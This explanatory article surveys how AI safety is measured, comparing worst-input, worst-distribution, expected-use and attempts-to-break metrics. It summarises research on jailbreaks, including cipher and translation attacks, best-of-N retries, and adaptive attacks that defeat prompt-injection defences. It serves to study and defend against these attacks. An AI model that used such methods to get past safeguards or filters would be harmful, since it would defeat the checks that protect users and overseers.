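# Worst-case inputs and worst-case distributions in measuring AI safety

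## What is being measured and how the measures can disagree

In a safety evaluation, people or programs give an AI system a set of inputs and record how much of its behaviour is unacceptable. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators, customers and governments use the results. The result is usually a percentage, but testers can choose what to measure. They can report how the system did on the single worst input, how often it fails under the most damaging mix of inputs that could plausibly occur, how often it fails in ordinary use, or how many tries an attacker needs to break it. Two systems can rank in opposite orders on different measures, even when every result is correct.

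### Why a prompt has a failure probability

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures unlikely tokens are picked more often. Each prompt (the text sent to the model) therefore has a probability of causing a failure, and someone who sends the same prompt twice may get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second.

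Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this number the elicitation probability. Let x be a prompt and o a random output of the model in reply to it, and let B(o) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then the elicitation probability is

p(x) = P[B(o) = 1].

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of unacceptable behaviour. The person, program or model that applies the definition is the judge, and a poor judge can make the measured failure rate worthless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model with written scoring instructions counted 2.7%. When the researchers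 read one model's answers, they found that 31 of the 50 had only translated the request back into English. The definitions and examples below assume a judge that makes no errors, which no real test has.

Low but non-zero elicitation probabilities are common, at least in small models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five such models without any trick or disguise. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer on 74.0%. The most resistant of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of that rise may be judge error, since a judge grading 10,000 answers has 10,000 chances to wrongly flag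 one as harmful, and the percentages are weak evidence about larger models. Still, a harmless single answer to a question did not mean that the probability of a harmful one was zero.

Lowering the temperature to 0 does not eliminate failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt 100 times at each setting and found failures in about 5.5% of outputs at temperature 0, against 7.6% at temperature 1. Most of the disagreement about safety measures comes from the difference between two patterns that could both produce a 5.5% average: the model fails occasionally on every prompt, or it fails every time on about one prompt in eighteen and never on the others.

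### Runs, attacks and mixes of inputs

An AI agent runs code, reads files and sends messages over many steps, so a tester has to look at the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of inputs, actions and results in one run. In one test in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a simulated malicious user starts with a legitimate task and then tries to steer the company's model towards a harmful goal over up to 15 turns. The judge grades the entire run, and a practical step towards the goal can count as a failure even if the model refuses later. The elicitation probability applies unchanged to agents if x is the starting situation and o is the trajectory that follows.

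A jailbreak is a way of rewording a request, or otherwise altering the conditions, so that a model complies with something it would normally refuse. The usual score for a jailbreak is its attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers normally compute this rate as a share of goals, such as "get instructions for a phishing website", rather than a share of attacks, and may make any number of attempts at each goal. They examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses per goal for the first method, but a single response for the second. A prompt that elicits a failure 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure in 392 independent draws, so the gap may have had little to do with the quality of the jailbreaks.

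Reflection AI uses "attack success rate" to mean the share of individual attempts that succeed, and separately reports the share of scenarios broken at least once as the "break rate". Below, attack success rate means the share of harmful goals an attack achieves under a stated rule for counting success.

The expected-use distribution, D, is the mix of inputs a system will probably meet once deployed, with common requests weighted more heavily than odd ones. The average of p(x) over D is the failure rate in expected use. The worst instance is the single prompt or trajectory with the highest elicitation probability or, where failures differ in severity, the one that produces the most severe failure. The worst-case distribution is the mix with the highest average failure rate among those the tester considers plausible. Its failure rate lies between the expected-use average and that of the worst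 instance.

### Two imaginary systems

Suppose System A has a 1% chance of failing on any given prompt. System B always fails on the 1% of prompts that are dangerous and never fails on the rest. Every failure is equally bad.

In expected use the two are level. A million queries produce about 10,000 failures from either one.

A has a 1% probability of failing on each prompt, so its score on its worst prompt is also 1%, while B scores 100% because it fails every time on its worst prompt.

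Suppose the mix of inputs shifts so that the dangerous prompts become ten times as common and make up 10% of traffic. A's failure rate stays the same because A has no especially dangerous prompts. B's failure rate rises to 10%. If the tester considers that shift the worst plausible one, 10% is B's failure rate under its worst-case distribution.

Finally, let an attacker try each goal 100 times with the same prompt, where one success is enough. The chance of at least one failure in N independent tries at a prompt is

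1 − (1 − p(x))ᴺ.

For A this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% of goals. For B it stays at 1%, because each prompt either always fails or never fails, so trying again doesn't change the result. A is already worse than B by the second try, when its figure reaches 1.99%.

| Measure | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate in expected use | 1% | 1% | Tie |
| Failure rate on the worst prompt | 1% | 100% | A |
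| Average when dangerous prompts are ten times as common | 1% | 10% | A |
| Share of goals achieved in 100 tries at the same prompt | 63% | 1% | B |

The last row assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker keeps sending the same prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that near-duplicate attempts, independent attempts and attempts that adapt to earlier replies produce different curves, so 63% is an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. If every try instead used a fresh prompt from the expected-use mix, B would also fail at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time.

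Real attackers reword their prompts, and rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to craft an attack. On Microsoft's Phi-4, one question had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, while its most harmful paraphrase had an estimated probability of 19%. B's 1% therefore holds only if its safe prompts stay safe when reworded, which a tester would have to check.

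The most common kind of test, which takes one output per prompt, cannot distinguish A from B if the tester draws the prompts at random from the expected-use mix. With 300 prompts, each system has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, and using more prompts would not distinguish them. Rerunning a prompt that produced a failure would quickly do so, because B would fail every time and A only one time in a hundred.

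Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about agents, where average accuracy looks the same whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or randomly on all of them. They run each task several times, take the share of successes s, and average (2s − 1)² over the tasks to get a consistency score. With enough runs, B would score a perfect 1 and A about 0.96. They prefer failures that people can anticipate, which has a practical advantage here because a developer who finds B's dangerous prompts can block them, while A has no particular prompts to block. But B's perfect score would not reduce the harm if one of those prompts were a request for help with a biological weapon and somebody sent it before the developer found it.

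That worry involves the severity of failures, which the example left out. When some failures are worse than others, a tester can replace the probability of failure with the expected loss, which is the average harm across outcomes, weighted by their probability. This average can still hide a rare disaster if most behaviour is harmless. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint.

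### The same pattern in real systems

No real model is purely A or B, but models lean one way or the other. The clearest demonstration is probably an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues on two Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 sampling settings. The one-try success rate stayed at around 20% across nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random. Higher temperatures lowered the failure probability of many prompts and raised that of many others from practically zero to slightly above it, so the average hardly changed while the model moved from something like B towards something like A.

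Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed as the number of samples per question increased. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the harmful questions than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. After 1,000 samples per question, Llama had answered more, and after 10,000 it had answered 74.0% of them, compared with 63.9% for Qwen. A buyer choosing the safer model would need to know how many times users are likely to retry a question.

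The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts allowed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that randomly alters letters and capitals with a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the random method did worse with one attempt per goal but better by the fifteenth.

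Clinical language models show a pattern closer to System B. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) covers 34 models answering clinical questions without reference material, and the dangerous errors clustered in a small set of questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 gave an answer that the researchers classed as high-risk. The match with System B is loose because these errors recurred across different models, not across repeated runs of one model. The result suggests that some inputs are dangerous for nearly every model, and that a second model brought in to check the first may well make the same mistake.

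A single attack on a single model can have several accurate success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested a jailbreak that teaches a model a made-up letter code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They ran 36 versions of it on 100 requests against the model Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average version on 16%, and for every request, at least one version worked. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker knows the best version, picks one at random, or has time to try them all.

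Developers have begun to publish more than one measure. Reflection AI commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test its model with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. On cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and instructions hidden in documents, individual attempts seldom worked, but the attacker eventually broke most of the scenarios. On biological and chemical weapons, it broke fewer than half. A reader who saw only the success rates per attempt would think the model much safer than a reader who saw only the share of scenarios broken.

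### Four views and three questions

People who work on AI safety tend to favor one of four measures: the result on the single worst input or trajectory, the average under the worst plausible distribution, the failure rate in expected use, or the number of attempts an attacker needs. They disagree about three things. The first is whether one failure does all the harm, as it might with a weapon recipe, or harm adds up over many small failures. The second is whether a test of feasible size can measure rare failures. The third is whether ordinary users or an adversary choose the inputs, and whether anyone can specify in advance which inputs are plausible.

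## The view that the single worst input or trajectory is what counts

People who hold this view judge a system by the worst thing anyone can get it to do. They would choose A over B in the hypothetical example above, however rare B's dangerous prompts are in ordinary traffic.

Part of the case for this view is that many safety claims have the form "this will never happen", which a single counterexample refutes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which reviews ways to test cars, aircraft and robots in simulation, separates safety properties (a bad event will not occur) from liveness properties (a good event will eventually occur). A tester can disprove a safety property with a single concrete run, but disproving a liveness property takes a formal argument, because the good event might still occur however long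 the tester waits.

Random testing is also a poor way to check that a system never fails. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compare a system that fails one time in a billion with one that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. Someone who deliberately looks for the failure may find it much sooner. If a capable adversary looks hard and finds nothing, that is evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

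As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, an attacker needs only one technique that works, while a defender has to protect against many. Whoever finds the technique can also share it, so an input that nobody had ever typed can become common within days. Partly for this reason, developers check before release for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. It is also why holders of this view distrust estimates of expected use, which are based on what people did before the attack was known.

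A worst-case test doesn't require an estimate of how probable each input is, but the tester still has to decide which inputs are allowed. An attacker who can rewrite the model's internal parameters can make any model fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a stated threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

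### From altered images to language models

The mathematical version of the view comes from image recognition. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of defending against them as a min-max problem:

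min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change δ that most increases the loss on one image. E averages this maximum loss over images drawn from the usual distribution, and training looks for the θ that minimizes this average. If the loss inside the brackets is small for some image, no allowed change will fool the network on that image, even one nobody has thought of, whereas earlier defences had mostly blocked particular known attacks.

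The formula is only partly a worst-case measure, because it takes the worst change to each image and then averages over images. Taking the worst image too would make the measure nearly useless, since any classifier that misclassified one ordinary photo would get the worst possible score. The attack success rate for language models has the same structure, with harmful goals in place of images.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a program that starts from a random allowed change and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. For several images, they started it from 100,000 points and ended with similar losses each time, which suggested they were close to the true maximum. Their best network kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on a harder set of small color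 photos.

Work on language models has neither of these advantages. Text has no obvious counterpart to a tiny change in a pixel, and the loss is much harder to maximise because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers of defences responded by testing less thoroughly. They used static attacks, fixed lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or ran general-purpose search programs with little computing power.

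Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and revises each attempt after seeing the result of the last. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. The researchers used search programs and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. The most resistant of four filters that try to detect attacks still failed 71% of the time.

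These figures are strong evidence that static tests can badly understate the worst case. They don't reliably show which defence is best, because the researchers tested each one on its developers' own benchmark and warn against comparing the scores. They also don't show how often real attackers would succeed, because the researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power to test whether anyone could break a defence, not how much work it would take.

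Later measurements found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, average attack success rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, adaptive attacks regained some success against most defences that had stopped the static attack. In a few cases they did worse than the static attack, mainly where the defence was already weak. Running both attacks and keeping the higher score therefore gives a better estimate of the worst case than running either alone.

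A defence can easily perform well on average and badly in the worst case. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector that gives every input an anomaly score and blocks those above a threshold. Researchers usually grade such a detector by how reliably it ranks unsafe inputs above safe ones in a fixed test set, but an attacker needs only one harmful input that scores below the threshold. The detector's developers expected that a determined attacker could find one, and they claim only that it catches unsafe inputs from people who are not trying to evade it.

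### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Testing an agent means searching for bad trajectories, a problem that engineers who test cars and aircraft have studied for longer than AI developers have. These engineers simulate a system under a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Let x be the whole sequence in one run, D(x) its probability in service, and F the set of sequences that end in failure. Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Falsification is the search for any x in F, most-likely failure analysis is the search for the x in F with the highest D(x), and failure probability estimation is the estimation of the total probability of F under D.

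The tasks carry over to language models if x is a prompt, D(x) its share of expected use and p(x) its elicitation probability:

| Task | Simulated vehicle | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x in F | Any x with p(x) above zero |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The x in F with the largest D(x) | The x with the largest D(x) × p(x) |
| Failure probability estimation | The sum of D(x) over F | The sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts |

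Falsification does not use D, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it, but the results can be worthless. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that in many settings a tester can almost always find a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver, human or automatic, to avoid a crash. Engineers learn nothing about their car from this crash, even though it is a real failure.

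Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure. A learning program acts as the adversary and chooses the disturbances one step at a time. At each step, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability is added to the program's score, so less probable choices lower the score more. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the run failed, or a penalty that depends on how close the run came to failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances gets the highest score.

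They used the method to search for the most likely ways that planes could come dangerously close when using prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They reported their findings to the development team. A variant runs a new system and an old one side by side and searches for the most likely failure that occurs only in the new one.

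The most likely failure is a measure that falls between the worst instance and the average. It gives engineers one concrete trajectory to replay and fix, as a worst-case search does, but it depends on an estimate of how probable the inputs are, as an average does. Its probability is also a lower bound on the failure rate, which is the combined probability of all failures.

The probability of the single most likely failure can be far lower than the total probability of failure. Suppose one system has a single failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another has 10,000 separate failures with a probability of 1 in a million each. The most likely failure is a thousand times more probable in the first system, but the second system fails ten times as often, in 1% of runs compared with 0.1%. Searches for individual failures are prone to this underestimate. According to *Failure Probability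 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) suggests mapping where failures lie and how probable they are, since the map will also include an example of a failure and the likeliest one. This is sensible when the tester has a credible estimate of the distribution D and can run enough tests. Someone who favors worst-case testing because they think D is unknowable would gain little from it.

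### Redwood's attempt to train failures away

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to train worst-case failures out of a language system, so that it would avoid even one catastrophic failure in use. The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any new sentence in which a character got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

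The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand until some got past the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the team added the successful attacks to the training data and trained a new classifier, a procedure called adversarial training. They also set the cutoff so strictly that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Human raters saw almost no loss of quality in the sentences that remained.

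After adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The team also collected 100,033 fresh snippets without any attack, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of those, and one intermediate version missed three.

These results give the worst-case view some support. The team could not tell the classifiers apart by labelling 100,033 ordinary snippets, but could by having a few contractors try to break them. By the strictest worst-case standard, though, nothing had improved, because people could still find failures in under an hour. The training only doubled the time this took, and even that may overstate the improvement, since the classifier could have learned to recognize the habits of these particular contractors. They tended to submit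 borderline injuries, and when the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant ones. The classifier also had only 304 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the times mean little for current models.

### Objections and replies

Critics of worst-case scores argue that a long enough search breaks every system, after which all systems score the same and a buyer can't use the score to choose between them. There is plenty of evidence that long searches break systems. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that draw out a chosen behaviour, and reached 100% success on part of a standard set of harmful requests.

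An attack success rate below 100% depends on the search for harmful inputs as well as on the system being tested. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports several attacks on six models, each with a capped number of queries. On one model, one attack succeeded 2% of the time and another 97%. On a second model, the same two attacks succeeded 100% and 30% of the time, respectively. Ranking the two models by one attack alone would give the opposite order from ranking them by the other.

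One reply is to run several attacks and keep the highest score for each model. The better of those two attacks reached at least 97% on four of the models but only 13% and 44% on the other two, so the systems did differ at limited effort. This makes it possible to rank the models again, but the result now depends on how much effort the tester allows, and it measures how hard a system is to break. Image researchers have long measured this by the smallest change to an image that fools a network. For text, the usual substitutes are the attacker's time or number of attempts.

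Some systems also hold up under attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence in which a fixed, proven rule, rather than a model's judgement, determines which actions are authorized. Against adaptive attackers, the share of injected instructions that the defence stopped fell from 94% to 87%, but none of 12 attempts to get an action authorized succeeded. Twelve failed attempts alone would be weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate of about one in five, but the researchers had also checked the rule exhaustively, which supports a claim of "never". Similarly, the attacks in *AutoDojo* generally did better against defences that relied on a trained model while running. This kind of defence requires a rule that someone can write precisely enough for a program to enforce, which is possible for "do not send email without the user's approval" but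 not for "do not help anyone build a weapon".

Another objection is that the inputs a search finds may never occur. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who cite security as their reason for studying an attack to give at least one realistic example of its use. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to fool self-driving cars, although papers often cite this threat. Redwood's contractors wrote both the story and its continuation, so some of the failures they found may be sentences that the story-writing model would almost never produce.

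The complaint is weaker for language models than it was for images. Li and colleagues' search produced prompts that people can read and understand, and the contestants recruited by Nasr and colleagues broke defences by writing text. Such inputs can clearly occur, and whether they will depends on whether anyone has a motive to look for them. Many people have a motive with a public chatbot that can answer chemistry questions, but hardly anyone does with a program that sorts a museum's own photographs, so a developer who spent months on that program's worst input would probably be wasting time.

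Defenders of the view can add that a worst-case result covers every distribution. If no allowed input fails more than 1% of the time, no mix of those inputs can either, however unexpected. This is correct for the true maximum failure rate, but a search gives only the worst input found so far, which may be much milder than the actual worst. A developer who searches less will therefore get a better score.

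For this reason, a failed search proves much less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On a selected subset of their scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. All of those scenarios were therefore breakable, and the automated search's failures were falsely reassuring. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that only disrupt the signal an attacking program follows, so the attack fails but the dangerous inputs remain.

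Vehicle engineers deal with the problem partly by measuring coverage, for example by finding the largest untested region of the space of disturbances. That works when a few numbers describe a disturbance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and no test will cover a noticeable fraction of them. Formal verification, which proves a property for all inputs, works on small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends testing any claimed improvement with attacks that the developer did not use in training and with a fresh adaptive attack on the finished system. If all these attacks fail, a reader can give the result some weight, provided the developer also discloses who searched, what they knew about the defence and how long they spent.

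## The view that the worst plausible distribution is what counts

A developer seldom knows exactly what mix of requests a system will receive after release, but usually knows something about it. For example, most users of a coding assistant will keep asking about code, while some unusual kind of request might become ten times as common. People who favor the worst plausible distribution use this knowledge to work out which mixes could reasonably occur, then judge the system by its average failure rate under the most damaging one. System B's dangerous prompts then count for more than their present 1% of traffic, but they don't determine the whole score.

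The method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning. The planner considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. This is a compromise between assuming that every probability is known, which produces plans that fail when the probabilities are wrong, and preparing only for the worst single outcome, which often produces plans too cautious to use. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who worked out in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

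### The definition and its two extremes

As before, D is the expected-use distribution and p(x) is the elicitation probability of prompt x. The tester first chooses a plausible set 𝒬, which is a collection of input distributions. For each distribution Q in the set, the average failure rate is the sum of Q(x)p(x) over all prompts. The score is the largest of these averages:

R(𝒬) = max over Q in 𝒬 of Σₓ Q(x) p(x).

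The worst-case distribution is the Q that produces the largest average. A developer training a system would then adjust it to make R as small as possible. A tester takes the system as it is and only has to find the maximum.

Rahimian and Mehrotra's 2019 review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes two extremes. If the set of distributions contains only D, the score is the ordinary average in expected use. If it contains every distribution over the allowed inputs, the score is the failure probability of the worst instance, because one of those distributions produces the worst prompt every time.

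The worst-instance view is therefore an extreme case of this one, and the two camps disagree mainly about which distributions are plausible. One prompt repeated forever is an absurd description of all the traffic to a public chatbot, but a fairly realistic one of what a single attacker sends after finding a jailbreak that works.

### A cap on how common any input can become

A tester may want a guarantee for every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of traffic. If Q is the distribution of prompts in one such subpopulation and D is the distribution over all traffic, then D = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where a is the subpopulation's share, which is at least α, and Q′ is the distribution of the remaining traffic. So Q(x) is at most D(x)/α, meaning that no prompt can be more than 1/α times as common under Q as under D.

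To find the worst Q, the tester ranks the prompts from highest to lowest failure probability and gives each one the most weight the cap allows until the weights add up to 1. The prompts that receive weight then make up exactly the worst α share of traffic, so the score is the average failure probability within that share. People in finance call this average the conditional value at risk and use it to measure how much a portfolio loses in bad times.

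When α is 10%, B's dangerous prompts make up a tenth of the worst 10% of traffic, so B scores 10%. B scores 2% when α is 50% and 100% when α is 1%. A scores 1% for all three values of α.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use this measure to check models before release. They rely on a standard result that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η:

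R = min over η of { η + (1/α) × average under D of max(p(x) − η, 0) }.

The best η is the failure probability at the edge of the worst α share. For B with α at 10%, the best η is 0, and the formula gives 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

Their method also lets the tester choose which attributes define a subpopulation. If the only attribute is the user's country, Q can change the share of requests that come from each country but not the mix of requests within a country. If every prompt counts as its own subpopulation, the worst Q can put extra weight on individual prompts, which makes the test much harsher. They illustrate the choice with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied considerably across combinations of age and race, and checking each attribute separately would have missed this.

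A tester who has only one recorded output per prompt can easily misuse the measure. Suppose systems A and B each answer 1,000 prompts once and each fail on ten. If the tester makes the ten prompts each system failed on ten times as common, both get a failure rate of 10%. That is correct for B but ten times too high for A. A failed on its ten prompts by chance, so the tester has given extra weight to unlucky outputs rather than dangerous prompts.

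Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a general version of this. Their proof applies when each result is either right or wrong and the plausible set limits how far Q may re-weight pairs of inputs and correct labels. Ranking systems by worst-case error then gives the same order as ranking them by average error, unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

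A tester can avoid the problem by sampling each prompt many times, by grading severity instead of recording pass or fail, or by restricting how the mix may shift. Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate the average loss for each combination of attributes from one part of the data. They then compute the tail average on the other part and correct for errors in the first estimate.

### Divergence and distance

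A cap limits every prompt separately. A tester can instead limit how much Q differs from D overall. The most common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(Q‖D) = Σₓ Q(x) ln( Q(x)/D(x) ).

The divergence is zero when Q and D are identical, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The plausible set contains every Q whose divergence from D is within a chosen limit.

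For B, suppose the share of dangerous prompts grows from 1% to 10% and the rest of the mix shrinks in proportion. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144.

A budget of about 0.14 nats therefore gives B a score of 10%, the same as a tenfold cap. The dangerous prompts reach half of all traffic at 1.61 nats and make up all of it at 4.61.

The two sets give B the same worst-case failure rate but can give very different rates for systems with rarer failures. A hypothetical System C that always fails on one prompt in a million, and never on the others, has a worst-case failure rate of 0.001% under the tenfold cap. Under the budget of 0.144 nats, the rate is about 1.7%, because the dangerous prompts can become more than 16,000 times as common. The divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase, so a huge relative increase in something very rare uses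 little of the budget. A tester who worries that a new jailbreak will suddenly become popular may want to allow such increases, while one who expects gradual change among existing users probably won't.

No distribution in either set can include a prompt that D never produces, because ten times zero is zero and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to a prompt that has none under D. A set built around past conversations therefore leaves out any new jailbreak. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, add that some other divergences have the opposite defect. With Burg entropy, for example, Q can shift a certain amount of probability to any input, however extreme.

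They also criticize divergences for ignoring how similar two inputs are. In their example, someone has a low-contrast copy of a photograph and wants a set around it that includes the true photograph. The comparison uses histograms, which count the pixels of each shade of grey. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the true photograph is 5.05 from the copy, while a version too dark to make out is only 2.33 away. Any set large enough to include the true photograph therefore also includes the dark version. This happens because the divergence compares how common each exact shade is and ignores that neighboring shades look alike.

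Gao and Kleywegt prefer the Wasserstein distance, which puts the true photograph at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0. It treats D as a pile of earth and measures the least effort needed to rearrange the pile into Q. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs. Each way of moving D's probability to form Q gives an average of d(x, x′)ʳ over everything moved, and the Wasserstein distance of order r is the r-th root of the smallest such average. (Mathematicians usually write p for the order, but here p is a probability.) Probability can move to a prompt that D never produces if that prompt is close enough to one that D does produce.

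Suppose that each of B's safe prompts becomes dangerous if someone changes five particular words, and that the budget is an average of one changed word per prompt, with r = 1. The worst Q has those five words changed in safe prompts that make up 20% of the traffic. This uses the whole budget, so the other prompts stay the same. B's failure rate rises from 1% to 21%, while A's stays at 1% because no rewording makes A more likely to fail.

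Searching through all these distributions one by one would be impossible, but Gao and Kleywegt prove that a search over a single number λ gives the same answer. With a budget of ε,

R = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λεʳ + average under D of max over x′ [ p(x′) − λ d(x, x′)ʳ ] }.

Here λ sets the penalty for changing an input. For each prompt x, the inner maximum is the highest value, over all rewordings x′, of the failure probability minus the penalty. In the example, the best λ is 0.2 per word. Turning a safe prompt into a dangerous one raises the failure probability by 1 and adds a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the net gain is zero. The total is then 0.2 + 0.01, or 21% again.

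Even with the formula, the calculation is hard to do for language models. The inner maximum is still a search for the worst rewording of each prompt, with all the weaknesses described above. The formula also requires a definition of the distance between two texts. Counting changed words puts "how do I kill a process" very close to "how do I kill a person", while a faithful paraphrase of either may be many words away.

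### Named groups

A simpler set of plausible distributions starts from groups that the tester names in advance, such as languages, professions or types of request. The set contains every mixture of the groups' input distributions. A mixture's failure rate is a weighted average of the groups' failure rates, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, and the score is that group's failure rate.

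Sagawa and colleagues made this approach popular in machine learning in 2020 under the name group DRO. Their best-known example is a program that tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a program can do well on average by using the background and still do badly on waterbirds photographed on land. Minimizing the worst group's loss instead of the average loss makes the program less likely to rely on the background.

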